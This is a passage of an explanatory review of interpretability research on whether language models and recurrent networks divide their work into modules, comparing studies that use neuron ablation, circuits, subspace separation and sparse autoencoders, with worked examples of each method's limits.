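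The overlap within domains is also modest. An index of 12.9 per cent means that two tasks from one domain share about 23 per cent of their top neurons. If all the tasks in a domain used a single module in the same way, they should share far more. The result better fits a looser arrangement, in which each task has its own mixture of neurons and related tasks have more similar mixtures than unrelated ones.

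Domains can overlap only slightly even when there is no gap between groups, as the earlier example with arithmetic and grammar scores showed. If scores for any two tasks follow bell curves and form a single cloud, a correlation of 0.5 between them would give the top 0.1 per cent for each task a Jaccard index of just under 3 per cent. A correlation slightly below 0.8 would give an index of about 13 per cent. The main result could therefore come from a population without groups, provided that scores are more strongly correlated within domains than across them.

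Han and colleagues also tried other cutoffs, which show the neurons in between more clearly. The accuracy losses in the table are for Qwen2.5-32B only, and the chance values are calculated for random sets.

| Neurons kept | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Overlap by chance | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
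| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

A single bell-shaped cloud with the same correlations would produce overlaps of about 30 per cent within domains and 14 per cent across them at the 5 per cent cutoff, but the actual figures are 14.1 and 10.2 per cent. The highest-scoring neurons must therefore be more specialised than such a cloud would allow. They could form small separate groups or be the tips of very steep peaks.

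The accuracy losses favour a continuum with peaks over separate modules. If each task depended on a module containing 0.1 per cent of the neurons, ablating more should do little further harm to its domain, but the loss there rises from 18.3 to 29.0 and then to 43.0 points. The added neurons also become gradually less specialised. Ablating the top 0.05 per cent reduces accuracy in the domain about 13 times as much as in other domains. For the neurons added in the next three steps, the ratio is about 4, then 2.6, then 1.3.

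This does not prove a continuum, because losses in accuracy don't simply add up. The cutoffs are also far apart, so a gap could lie somewhere between 0.1 and 1 per cent. If different tasks had modules of different sizes, averaging over the tasks would still produce a gradual decline. A plot of the full distribution of scores for individual tasks would be more informative than a few cutoffs.

### GPT-2 and the wording of the problems

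Tasks from one domain often use similar words. Physical problems mention objects and materials, for instance, and social problems mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues therefore considered whether the model might be sorting the problems by topic rather than using different neurons to solve them.

Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, an older model with 124 million parameters. A model had to solve both problems in a pair to be marked correct, which would happen 25 per cent of the time by guessing. GPT-2 scored 77 per cent in language but only 3 to 9 per cent in the three kinds of reasoning, because it usually preferred the same answer to both problems. Its top neurons for language differed from those for reasoning, but those for the three kinds of reasoning were hardly distinct from one another. When the language tasks were left out, overlap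 within domains was only 1.6 times the overlap across them.

This makes it unlikely that the method finds four domains in every model. But it doesn't show that reasoning ability explains the difference, because GPT-2 also has less than a hundredth of the parameters of any of the other models. A large model from an early stage of its training, before it could do the tasks, would be a better comparison.

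Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the wording of the problems, using four measures of similarity that ranged from shared vocabulary to the meaning of whole sentences. They scored how well each grouping matched the four domains, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Groups based on shared neurons scored 0.78, while the best wording measure scored 0.39. Tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than expected from the similarity of their wording. This is good evidence that shared topics don't fully explain the overlap in neurons. The score of 0.78 is slightly inflated, because the researchers set the clustering algorithm to form exactly four groups.

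These controls compare the problems but not the answers. The attribution scores come from the last token before the answer, where a model is about to produce a number, an emotion or a verb. A neuron that merely makes numbers more likely could therefore contribute to the overlap between arithmetic tasks, even if it plays no part in the calculation. Testing tasks that require different reasoning but the same kind of answer would help to show whether this happens.

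### Languages separate, school subjects do not

In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) reached a more mixed conclusion with three smaller models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They compared dividing text into four groups of academic subjects (quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science) with dividing it into English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

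They measured a neuron's selectivity by its average activity, ignoring whether the activity was positive or negative:

share for a domain = average activity in that domain / sum of the averages for all four domains.

A neuron with no preference has a share of 25 per cent for each of the four domains. If a neuron's average activity is 3 on Chinese text and 0.5 on each of the other three domains, its share for Chinese is 3/4.5, or 67 per cent.

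None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 60 per cent for any group of subjects, and 99 per cent of them had no share above 39 per cent. For languages and code, between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent of the neurons in each model had a share above 60 per cent.

For each domain, Armstrong and colleagues then set the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest shares for that domain to zero, and compared the damage with the damage from zeroing a random 2 per cent. They measured damage for languages and code in nats. An increase of 1 nat means the probability the model gives the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

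| Model | Damage to the same language or code | Damage to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.82 nats | −0.012 nats |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.19 nats | −0.060 nats |
| Mistral-7B | 3.37 nats | 0.006 nats |

In Mistral-7B, the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 29 in the targeted language and hardly changed in the others. The largest effect was 8.58 nats, for Chinese in the same model. Armstrong and colleagues also report that damage to the targeted domain was up to 595 times the damage to other domains. Such ratios are so large mainly because the damage to other domains is close to zero, and the absolute figures are convincing without them.

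For academic subjects, they describe the damage as flat, which is slightly too strong because the results show weak specialisation, though no sign of a module. Setting a subject's own neurons to zero lowered accuracy on it by 0.12 to 0.18 more than random ablation did, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. The same ablation lowered accuracy on other subjects by 0.03 to 0.08. The ratio between the two drops never exceeded 2.4, and ablating the neurons for elementary science lowered accuracy on every subject.

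The overlap between the sets would not have revealed the difference between languages and subjects, because it was low for both. For languages and code, the Jaccard index between sets was at most 0.3 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for random sets of the same size. For most sets for academic subjects, it was below 0.2 per cent, even though none of their neurons was strongly selective. The overlap is low because a neuron's shares must add up to 100 per cent, so a high share for one domain leaves less for the others.

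The neurons for a particular language may come closer to forming a group with a clear boundary. In Mistral-7B, ablating the top 0.5 per cent of neurons for Chinese did 6.09 nats of damage. The next 1.5 per cent added 2.49 nats, and the 3 per cent after that added only 0.45. A small module would produce this levelling off, but the damage could also level off because the model was already predicting Chinese about as badly as it could.

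It is unclear how typical this concentration is. Armstrong and colleagues list among their contributions the finding that 2 per cent of neurons account for about 94 per cent of the maximum damage, but they report an average of 72 per cent in their results section. English had the most gradual curve in all three models.

The neurons selective for English and code are spread evenly across the layers, while those for Spanish and Chinese are most common in the last layers. Within layers, every block of 128 consecutive neurons contained some selective ones. This spread within layers matters to engineers who want to compress one part of a model and leave the rest alone, but it is not evidence against modules, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary.

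### Code neurons and mathematics

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the models on 150 school mathematics word problems, all in English. The table shows the percentage that each model solved with different groups of neurons set to zero.

| Neurons set to zero | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
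| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

The code neurons mattered most in every model. Without them, accuracy was 16 to 24 points lower than after random ablation. With 150 problems, each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, which may explain why random ablation seemed to improve Qwen2.5-1.5B. The effect of removing the code neurons is too large and consistent for sampling error to explain.

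So these neurons are used for more than code. They may carry out steps that code and mathematics have in common, or they may just handle numbers and symbols. Han and colleagues likewise found that mathematics and code tasks share more neurons than mathematics and physical reasoning tasks do. A researcher who had tested only the four kinds of text would have called these neurons a code module, which is too narrow a name.

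### Decodable but not stored separately

Although the academic subjects had no neurons of their own, a simple classifier identified a question's subject group from the models' activity with over 85 per cent accuracy. Both findings can be true because a classifier can add up many small differences.

For example, suppose a neuron's activity is on average 0.2 standard deviations higher for biology questions than for physics questions. Someone who guessed the subject from this neuron alone would be right 54 per cent of the time. With 100 such neurons that vary independently, the sum of their activity would differ by two standard deviations, and the guess would be right 84 per cent of the time. With 400 neurons, this would rise to 98 per cent. Yet each neuron is almost equally active for both subjects, so there is no set of biology neurons to remove.

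A classifier that detects a topic or an intention in a model's activity is therefore no evidence that the model has a module for it. This may not matter for monitoring, because a classifier can use information spread over many neurons.

### Separate texts, separate neurons?

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference between languages and subjects to the training data. Chinese and English texts consist of largely different tokens, so training on Chinese text mostly changes parameters that are useful for Chinese rather than those useful for English. After billions of tokens, some neurons serve only one language. Questions about cell biology and differential equations, by contrast, use the same grammar and much of the same vocabulary, so training on either updates largely the same parameters.

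The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. They used three models that were already trained, and did not vary the training data. Part of their argument is that ablating the Chinese neurons lowered mathematics accuracy by 10 points in Llama-3.2-3B but made little difference in the other two models. They attribute this to how much mathematics in Chinese each model saw during training, but they had to assume those amounts. A proper test would be to train otherwise identical models on two languages and vary how many tokens the languages share.

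The study's evidence for its claim about size is also weak. Damage to the targeted language increased from the smallest model to the largest, but the three models come from different companies and differ in many ways besides size. Armstrong and colleagues used a single random seed and the same random set of neurons for every comparison within a model, so they could not measure how much the results would vary with a different random set. They also note that four broad groups of subjects may hide specialisation in narrower ones.

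### Why both studies can be right

The most important difference between the studies is what they measured, which may explain why Han and colleagues found separation between kinds of reasoning while Armstrong and colleagues found almost none between subjects. A neuron that is equally active on all four groups of subjects has a share of 25 per cent for each, even if its activity affects the answer in only one. Armstrong and colleagues would call this neuron unselective, but Han and colleagues would count it as specialised if its activity changed with the problem and influenced the answer.

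The paired problems also cancel out shared grammar, vocabulary and format, because neurons that respond the same way to both problems get low scores. The scores therefore pick out the small part of the activity that decides an answer. Average activity covers everything the model does with a text, including its processing of these shared features.

The domains also differ. Biology and history questions may both mainly require recalling facts, whereas multiplying numbers and judging someone's feelings have little in common. The smallest model in one study also has more than three times as many parameters as the largest in the other, and specialisation could increase with size. To find out which difference matters most, someone would have to apply both measures to both sets of tasks in the same model.

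The two studies also used different criteria to identify neurons. Armstrong and colleagues asked whether any neuron passes a fixed level of selectivity, while Han and colleagues took the highest-ranking neurons whatever their level. Every population has a top 0.1 per cent, even if none of its neurons are specialists. If kinds of reasoning form steep peaks and school subjects form low, broad ones, we should expect both results.

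### Is there a language network?

Before these studies, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked for a counterpart to the brain's language network, the set of regions that respond to language but not to mathematics or music. Neuroscientists locate this network by comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to lists of invented words. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the same contrast to language models and selected the neurons whose activity differed most. Ablating these neurons impaired language more than ablating the same number of other neurons, as Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) describe in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. According to Han and colleagues, the method gave mixed results for reasoning.

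Hanna and colleagues think the evidence for a language network is flawed. Language models contain a few outlier neurons whose activations can be 20 times larger than those of other neurons in the same layer. A method that looks for large differences in activation is likely to select these outliers. Setting them to zero severely damages the model in general, so it would fail at language even if the selected neurons had no special role in it. To rule this out, a researcher would have to show that abilities other than language survive.

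Hanna and colleagues themselves looked for circuits, meaning the smallest set of connections that lets a model do a task when everything else carries activity from a corrupted version of the problem. Ablation usually shows which neurons a task needs, but a circuit should also be enough for the task. The connections run between blocks of neurons and attention heads, components that move information from one word to another. The measure of success is

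faithfulness = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0),

where m is the performance of the intact model, m_C is its performance with only the circuit intact, and m_0 is its performance with everything corrupted. If these are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.6, for example, the circuit's faithfulness is 1.2/1.4, or 86 per cent. The researchers added connections in order of importance until faithfulness reached 85 per cent.

They compared five formal tasks, which concern grammar and word meaning, with five functional ones, such as recalling a country's capital or tracking which object is in which box. If models had a language network, circuits for the formal tasks should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with those for the functional tasks. Results from five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters give little support for such a network. The median overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.15 between formal tasks, 0.11 between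 functional tasks and 0.11 between the two kinds.

The index can be low here even when two circuits overlap heavily, because the circuits differ in size. The circuit for matching verbs to subjects contained 0.71 per cent of a model's connections on average, and the one for recalling the colours of objects contained 3.00 per cent. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their index would be only 0.24.

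When the researchers tested each circuit on the other tasks, circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and the reverse held for functional circuits. The two groups therefore look separate by what they can do, though not by which connections they contain. Circuits that share few connections can still do well on each other's tasks if those few are especially important, or if different connections can do the same work.

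### The neurons for grammatical agreement

Even if there is no single language network, narrower parts of language might still share neurons. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested 67 grammatical phenomena in English, with 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences for each. They studied individual dimensions of the residual stream, the common store that each layer reads from and adds to, rather than neurons inside the layers. In seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, they selected the 1 per cent of dimensions whose activity differed most between correct and incorrect sentences.

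The researchers first checked that the selection was stable. When they split the sentences for one phenomenon in half, the two halves gave sets that shared 63 to 95 per cent of their members, compared with 1 per cent when they labelled correct sentences at random. This check gives an upper limit for comparisons between tasks, because if two halves of one task share only 63 per cent, we should not expect two different tasks to share more.

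Ablating the selected dimensions lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 points for random ones. The loss varied widely between models. It was 20.91 points in Gemma but only 0.76 in DeepSeek, where the selected dimensions did not reliably affect accuracy.

The overlaps form a graded series, with the highest values for agreement, the rule that words must match in features such as number or gender:

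- Two tests of whether a noun matches "this" or "these" shared 86 per cent of their dimensions.
- All the tests of that kind shared 69 per cent on average.
- Tests of whether a verb matches its subject shared 40 per cent, and tests of words such as "himself" and "herself" shared 23 per cent.
- Tests from two different kinds of agreement shared 15 to 23 per cent.
- Tests of agreement shared only 6 to 8 per cent with tests of other grammatical phenomena.

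Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for the models, and the drop from at least 15 per cent to at most 8 supports this. But several other categories from linguistics, such as the rules for quantifiers, had almost no overlap among their members. The most general dimension in any model was in the top 1 per cent for 52 of the 67 phenomena. The models therefore have no core that every grammatical rule relies on, at least among the most responsive dimensions.

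Five of the eight language tasks used by Han and colleagues test agreement, and a sixth asks for an invented word in the form, singular or plural, that matches a given number. Their "language neurons" may therefore be mostly neurons for agreement. To show that a model has one set of neurons for language, they would need more tasks that involve word order, word meaning and the structure of longer sentences.

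### Models with built-in compartments

Mixture-of-experts models send each token to only a few of their blocks of neurons, so they might separate functions more clearly than ordinary "dense" models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of model in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* by imitating aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and often without grammar, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

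The researchers trained copies of two related models, the dense OLMo and the mixture-of-experts OLMoE, on transcripts from patients with each type. They recorded which parts of the models contributed most to learning the patients' speech. They then damaged up to 2 per cent of those parts in the original models and gave the damaged models a text version of a clinical test.

In the dense model, the parts linked to the two types mattered for much the same grammatical phenomena, and damaging either set led to similar scores at the highest level of damage. In the mixture-of-experts model, the two sets differed more in which phenomena they mattered for, and damaging the Wernicke parts lowered scores faster. In both models, targeted damage did more harm than the same amount of random damage.

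Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that experts make functions easier to localise, but they compare parts of different sizes. In OLMoE, each part is a whole expert. There are 64 experts in each of 16 layers, so 2 per cent is only about 20 experts. In OLMo, a dense model, the parts are individual neurons or small groups of them. An expert's score averages over many neurons, so the coarser division could explain some of the clearer pattern. A fairer test would group OLMo's neurons into blocks as large as the experts.

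A lower total score is also weak evidence of separate functions, because one kind of damage may be more severe. To rule this out, the researchers would need a double dissociation. They also say it is unclear whether damage to experts looks local because the experts have separate functions or because of how the model routes tokens.

### Neurons that every task needs

All these studies look for differences between tasks, but models also contain neurons that every task depends on. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and answering in another language. They selected the neurons that were among the most active for all four, then set more and more of them to zero until the models failed. They use "neuron" broadly, to include channels inside attention heads.

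In one version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, removing 90 of these "keystone" neurons, 0.007 per cent of the total, reduced the model's scores to zero on tests of all four abilities. Removing 90 random neurons barely changed its scores. Most of the other models had a similarly small set, usually below 0.2 per cent of all neurons. Different prompts led to largely the same neurons.

Guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options would score about 25 per cent, so a model that scores zero is no longer giving usable answers. The zero score therefore does not mean that these neurons store all the model's knowledge. When Ji and colleagues fixed the neurons at their average activation, the model failed just as completely, so the neurons do more than supply a constant signal.

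A model can have keystone neurons and still have modules elsewhere, just as separate departments of a company can share a power supply. But they rule out a complete division in which each task depends only on its own neurons. How many keystone neurons a study finds depends on its method. Armstrong and colleagues excluded the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest overall activity before looking for specialists, because removing those neurons harms every domain. Attribution patching gives a low score to any neuron whose activation is the same for both problems in a pair, even if the model depends on it heavily.

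Keystone neurons also make it easy to mistake general damage for evidence of specialisation. If a supposed language module contains even a few of them, ablating the module will make other abilities fail along with language, but researchers will see this only if they test those abilities too.

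## Can there be separate parts when no single neuron is specialised?

Ablating neurons can fail to reveal a division of labour, because two functions may use exactly the same neurons and still be separate if each has its own pattern of activity over them.

### Two functions on two neurons

The activity of two neurons can be plotted as a point on a graph, with neuron 1's activation on the horizontal axis and neuron 2's on the vertical axis. The pair might carry one number for arithmetic and one for grammar. In the simplest arrangement, the arithmetic number moves the point horizontally and the grammar number moves it vertically, so each neuron is specialised.

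If we rotate this arrangement by 45 degrees, arithmetic moves the point along one diagonal and grammar moves it along the other. Both neurons now respond to both numbers:

neuron 1 = 0.71 × (arithmetic − grammar)

neuron 2 = 0.71 × (arithmetic + grammar)

The rotation loses no information, because later neurons can recover the arithmetic number as 0.71 × (neuron 1 + neuron 2) and the grammar number as 0.71 × (neuron 2 − neuron 1). The table shows what they recover when the arithmetic number is 4, the grammar number is 2 and a researcher removes part of the activity.

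| Removed | Arithmetic | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Movement along the arithmetic diagonal | 0 | 2 |
| Movement along the grammar diagonal | 4 | 0 |

Ablating either neuron corrupts both numbers, so a researcher who tried only this would conclude that the functions are inseparable. Removing the movement along either diagonal erases one number and leaves the other intact, which is a perfect double dissociation. In a large layer, a function may need many directions, which together form a subspace.

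Neurons are still special directions in many layers, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. For example, setting negative values to zero along the neuron axes gives a different result from doing so along rotated axes. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, argues that this often encourages features to line up with neurons. A feature is a direction, or another pattern of activation, that represents something. Olah adds that many neurons nevertheless make no sense on their own.

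One reason single neurons are not specialised may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Two neurons can represent three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. When only feature 2 is active, with a strength of 4, the reading is 4 along its own direction and −2 along each of the other two. If later neurons set negative readings to zero, only feature 2 remains. But when features 1 and 2 are both active with a strength of 4, the reading for each is only 2. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

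Removing the direction of feature 1 also lowers the reading for feature 2 from 4 to 3, even if feature 1 was inactive. No rotation can prevent this, because a two-dimensional graph can have only two directions at right angles. When functions are simply rotated relative to the neurons, they don't interfere at all, and they look mixed only because neurons were chosen as the parts to test. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, point out that neither superposition nor the spreading of features over many neurons determines whether one computation can fail while another survives.

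### Clusters that come and go with the activation function

Recurrent networks trained on many tasks are a good place to look for such hidden separation. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained networks of 256 neurons on 20 short tasks like those neuroscientists give monkeys. One task was to report which of two stimuli was stronger, and another was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus.

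For each task, the team measured how much each neuron's activity varied across stimulus conditions. They then compared pairs of tasks using fractional task variance, which is the difference between the two variances divided by their sum, the same form as the selectivity index. A neuron that varies only in task A scores 1, and one that varies only in task B scores −1. In networks with the softplus activation function, whose output is always positive and has no upper limit, most neurons scored near 1 or −1 for the comparison and opposite-direction tasks, with few in the gap between, as the discrete model predicts. In networks with tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1, the scores formed a single peak around zero.

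Across 256 networks with different settings, the activation function affected the number of clusters more than any other setting. Over 80 per cent of the networks with softplus or a similar function had more than five clusters. About 80 per cent of those with tanh, or with a version of tanh that never goes below zero, had two. The clustering method could not return fewer than two clusters, so this result probably means that it found no clear groups.

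Yang and colleagues suggested that networks without clusters might need methods that study all the neurons together. They also noted that blending the neurons of a clustered network would hide its clusters without changing how the network combines parts of tasks.

### Reusable patterns of activity

In softplus networks, damaging one cluster impaired every task that shared a certain computation, so the clusters did not correspond to whole tasks. The 2019 study left the reason open. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) traced this to patterns of change over time that the network reuses.

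The simplest such pattern is a fixed point, a state of activity that stays the same from one moment to the next. If nearby states move towards it, the network can use it as a memory. A network that has to remember a direction can use a ring of fixed points, one for each angle. Driscoll and colleagues call such arrangements dynamical motifs. Networks trained on 15 tasks used the same ring for several tasks that required remembering a direction, and the same pair of fixed points for two tasks that required remembering a category.

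Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two tasks shared a motif by varying the input that specifies the task. They changed it gradually from one task's signal to the other's and tracked the fixed points at 20 intermediate settings. The relevant fixed point moved smoothly and kept the same character for the two category tasks, but for a pair of tasks with little in common, it jumped to a distant location partway through. They caution that another route between the two signals might have avoided the jump.

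This method directly examines intermediate cases, which most studies of neurons leave out. It also shows that a network can have separate parts with continuous variation inside them. A ring of fixed points may be separate from the network's other motifs, while the directions stored along the ring form a continuum.

The borders between clusters of neurons were less definite. The researchers had to divide the neurons using an arbitrary threshold, which they say sometimes merged clusters. Networks almost ten times larger also shared motifs, so the sharing did not come from a shortage of neurons.

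Driscoll and colleagues think tanh networks have similar clusters that are "not aligned to unit axes", meaning that they correspond to combinations of neurons. Their explanation is that a network keeps motifs from interfering by placing them in subspaces at right angles. If activity can't be negative, two patterns are at right angles only when they share no active neurons. If it can be negative, both patterns can use every neuron, as the diagonals in the two-neuron graph do. This can't be the whole explanation, because the networks with the non-negative version of tanh mostly lacked clusters too.

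The evidence for hidden clusters in tanh networks was indirect. The stages of different tasks resembled one another in much the same way as in softplus networks, which suggests a similar organisation. A stronger test would be to remove a subspace and see which tasks fail.

### A search for separable subspaces

Saha and colleagues carried out this test. They multiply a layer's activity, h, by a matrix Q to obtain a new set of coordinates, and divide these into three blocks: one for function A, one for function B and one for everything else. They allow three kinds of matrix, each more flexible than the last:

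- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block contains whole neurons.
- An orthogonal matrix rotates the activity, so each block can combine neurons, but all lengths and angles stay the same.
- A bounded linear map can also stretch and shear the activity, within a limit.

When two functions use directions that are not at right angles, a linear map can stretch the activity until they are, whereas a rotation leaves the angle between them unchanged. The limit on stretching matters because, without it, a linear map can separate any two directions that differ at all. Closer directions require the map to stretch the activity more unevenly, which magnifies small errors more. If the directions are 60 degrees apart, the map has to stretch the activity 1.7 times as much in one direction as in another. The ratio is 11 at 10 degrees and 115 at 1 degree.

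The researchers trained recurrent networks on 11 of the tasks. They then trained the matrix so that a simple readout could perform task A from block A and task B from block B. To test the result, they ran the network on new trials, set one block to zero at every time step and converted the activity back before the network continued. They summarised the damage with a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(T₁, T₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0).

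T₁ and T₂ are the losses in accuracy on each task when its own block is removed, and C₁ and C₂ are the collateral losses on the other task. The index is strict because it subtracts the larger collateral loss from the smaller loss on a block's own task. If removing block A lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on task A and 10 on task B, and removing block B lowers it by 50 on task B and 5 on task A, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

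The main results are for the opposite-direction task and the comparison task. In the softplus network, 74 per cent of neurons varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other. In the tanh network, only 30 per cent did.

| How the blocks were chosen | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons assigned by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Neurons assigned by a trained permutation | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
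| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network therefore contained a division that no assignment of whole neurons revealed. A random response would count as correct about 20 per cent of the time, so the index can hardly exceed 0.8, which means the softplus network was almost perfectly divided and the tanh network partly divided. Small differences in the table mean little. For example, the drop from 0.73 to 0.70 must come from imperfect training, because every rotation is also a linear map and the best linear map therefore can't be worse than the best rotation.

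The separation also depended on the choice of tasks. Saha and colleagues tried two pairs of tasks that share a computation, such as the comparison task with and without a delay. Even with the most favourable settings for the linear map, the index never rose above about 0.05 in either kind of network. This fits Driscoll and colleagues' finding that networks reuse parts for shared computations. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes a similar pattern in 20 networks trained on five tasks that involve choosing between goods. Four tasks used largely overlapping subspaces, while the fifth, which presented the options one after another, used a subspace nearly at right angles to the others.

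### Colour and motion

Saha and colleagues also trained ten tanh networks on the colour-or-motion task, in which a cue indicates whether to judge colour or motion. Assigning neurons to blocks and using rotations both failed here, but linear maps succeeded, with an index of about 0.28 when each block had 15 of the 256 dimensions. The networks were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so total loss of one ability without harm to the other would give an index of only about 0.37.

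| Removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| Everything else | 72% | 72% |

The bottom row shows that the two abilities also depend on activity outside their own subspaces. The network is better described as two separable parts plus a shared remainder than as two modules.

The index rose as the researchers made the subspaces larger and levelled off at 15 to 20 dimensions. A module with a definite size would produce this result, but by then accuracy on the targeted task had also fallen almost to chance.

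The ablation was necessary because a direction can carry information about a function without the network depending on it, as a comparison with an older method shows. Using that method, the researchers found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal, and did the same for colour. The two directions were nearly at right angles and predicted the signals well, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

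### Content, style, grammar and meaning

In larger networks, Saha and colleagues looked for content and style subspaces in image models, and for syntax (grammatical form) and semantics (meaning) subspaces in language models. For the image models, they redrew 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings. They trained the matrix so that versions of the same photograph lay close together in the content subspace, and images in the same style lay close together in the style subspace. For the language models, they used paraphrases, along with sentences that had the same grammatical structure but different words.

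They tested the subspaces by retrieval. For each new image, they found its 99 nearest neighbours in the style subspace and counted how many shared its style. The style ratio divides this count by the same count for the content subspace. The content ratio divides the number of neighbours with matching content in the content subspace by the number in the style subspace. A ratio of 1 means no separation. For language, they used a score that is 0 if both subspaces find the right sentences equally often and 1 if only the intended subspace finds any. The table gives results for Swin-Base, an image model, and GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

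| Kind of matrix | Style ratio | Content ratio | Syntax score | Semantics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Bounded linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Most of the other image models followed the same pattern. The exception was the ResNet family, where even linear maps barely separated style from content. In ResNet-50, for example, both ratios were about 1.2.

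The labels "syntax" and "semantics" may be too strong. Paraphrases often share words, as Saha and colleagues acknowledge. Their printed examples of sentences with the same structure also share small words such as "through", "their" and "when". A subspace that encoded these words could be enough to match many of the sentences without representing grammar in any deeper sense.

### Could a flexible map separate anything?

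One objection is that the researchers chose in advance which functions the method would separate. A layer has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a flexible enough map might separate any two labelled functions, even if the network doesn't process them separately.

Testing on new data rules out the simplest version of this objection, since a map that had only memorised its training examples would fail. Saha and colleagues also ran controls. In the ten colour-and-motion networks, maps trained on the true answers had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers and 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts. In Swin-Base, shuffling the content and style labels reduced the separation to chance.

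Another control used two properties that can't be independent. The researchers drew handwritten digits in 100 styles and tried to separate the exact image from the digit it showed. Anyone who knows the exact image also knows the digit, so a subspace with all the information about the image must also contain the information about the digit. The method failed to separate this pair, though it separated content from style in the same images.

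These controls show that the method finds something in the activity, but they are less informative about whether the network treats the two properties separately. The researchers combined every photograph with every style, so an image's content does not predict its style. If one set of weighted sums reveals the content and another reveals the style, a linear map can place the two sets in different blocks. Good retrieval may therefore mainly show that both properties are easy to read from the activity. Applying the same method to an untrained network would help show how much of the separation comes from learning.

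Some image results also relied on the map stretching the activity much more in one direction than in another, by a factor of about 10,000 in a few settings. In two dimensions, that factor would be enough to separate directions a hundredth of a degree apart. Most solutions were far less extreme, and the researchers found separation across a wide range of values.

Comparisons with brain scans provide some independent support. The style subspace better predicted activity in early visual areas, and the content subspace better predicted activity in areas involved in recognising objects. But this too only shows what information each subspace contains. Saha and colleagues did not ablate the subspaces in the image and language models, though they suggest testing whether removing the content subspace impairs object recognition and spares judgements of texture. So far, only the recurrent networks provide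 causal evidence for modules that run across neurons.

### Finding features without naming them first

Saha and colleagues had to choose two functions in advance, but sparse autoencoders produce a long list of directions without anyone specifying what to look for. Researchers use them because single neurons often have no consistent meaning. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If superposition causes this, the model's real features are directions, and there may be more of them than neurons.

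A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activity of a larger one. It works in two steps. Given a layer's activity h, it first calculates a strength for each feature in its dictionary:

f = ReLU(W h + b),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and W and b are learned. It then tries to rebuild the original activity by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises

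|h − rebuilt h|² + λ × (sum of all strengths).

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises every active feature, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each piece of text with only a few of them. The number λ sets the balance between the two. The researcher then names each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a one-layer language model. According to Anthropic's summary, they decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that such features have predictable effects on a model's output and locate what a model uses for a task more precisely than other methods do.

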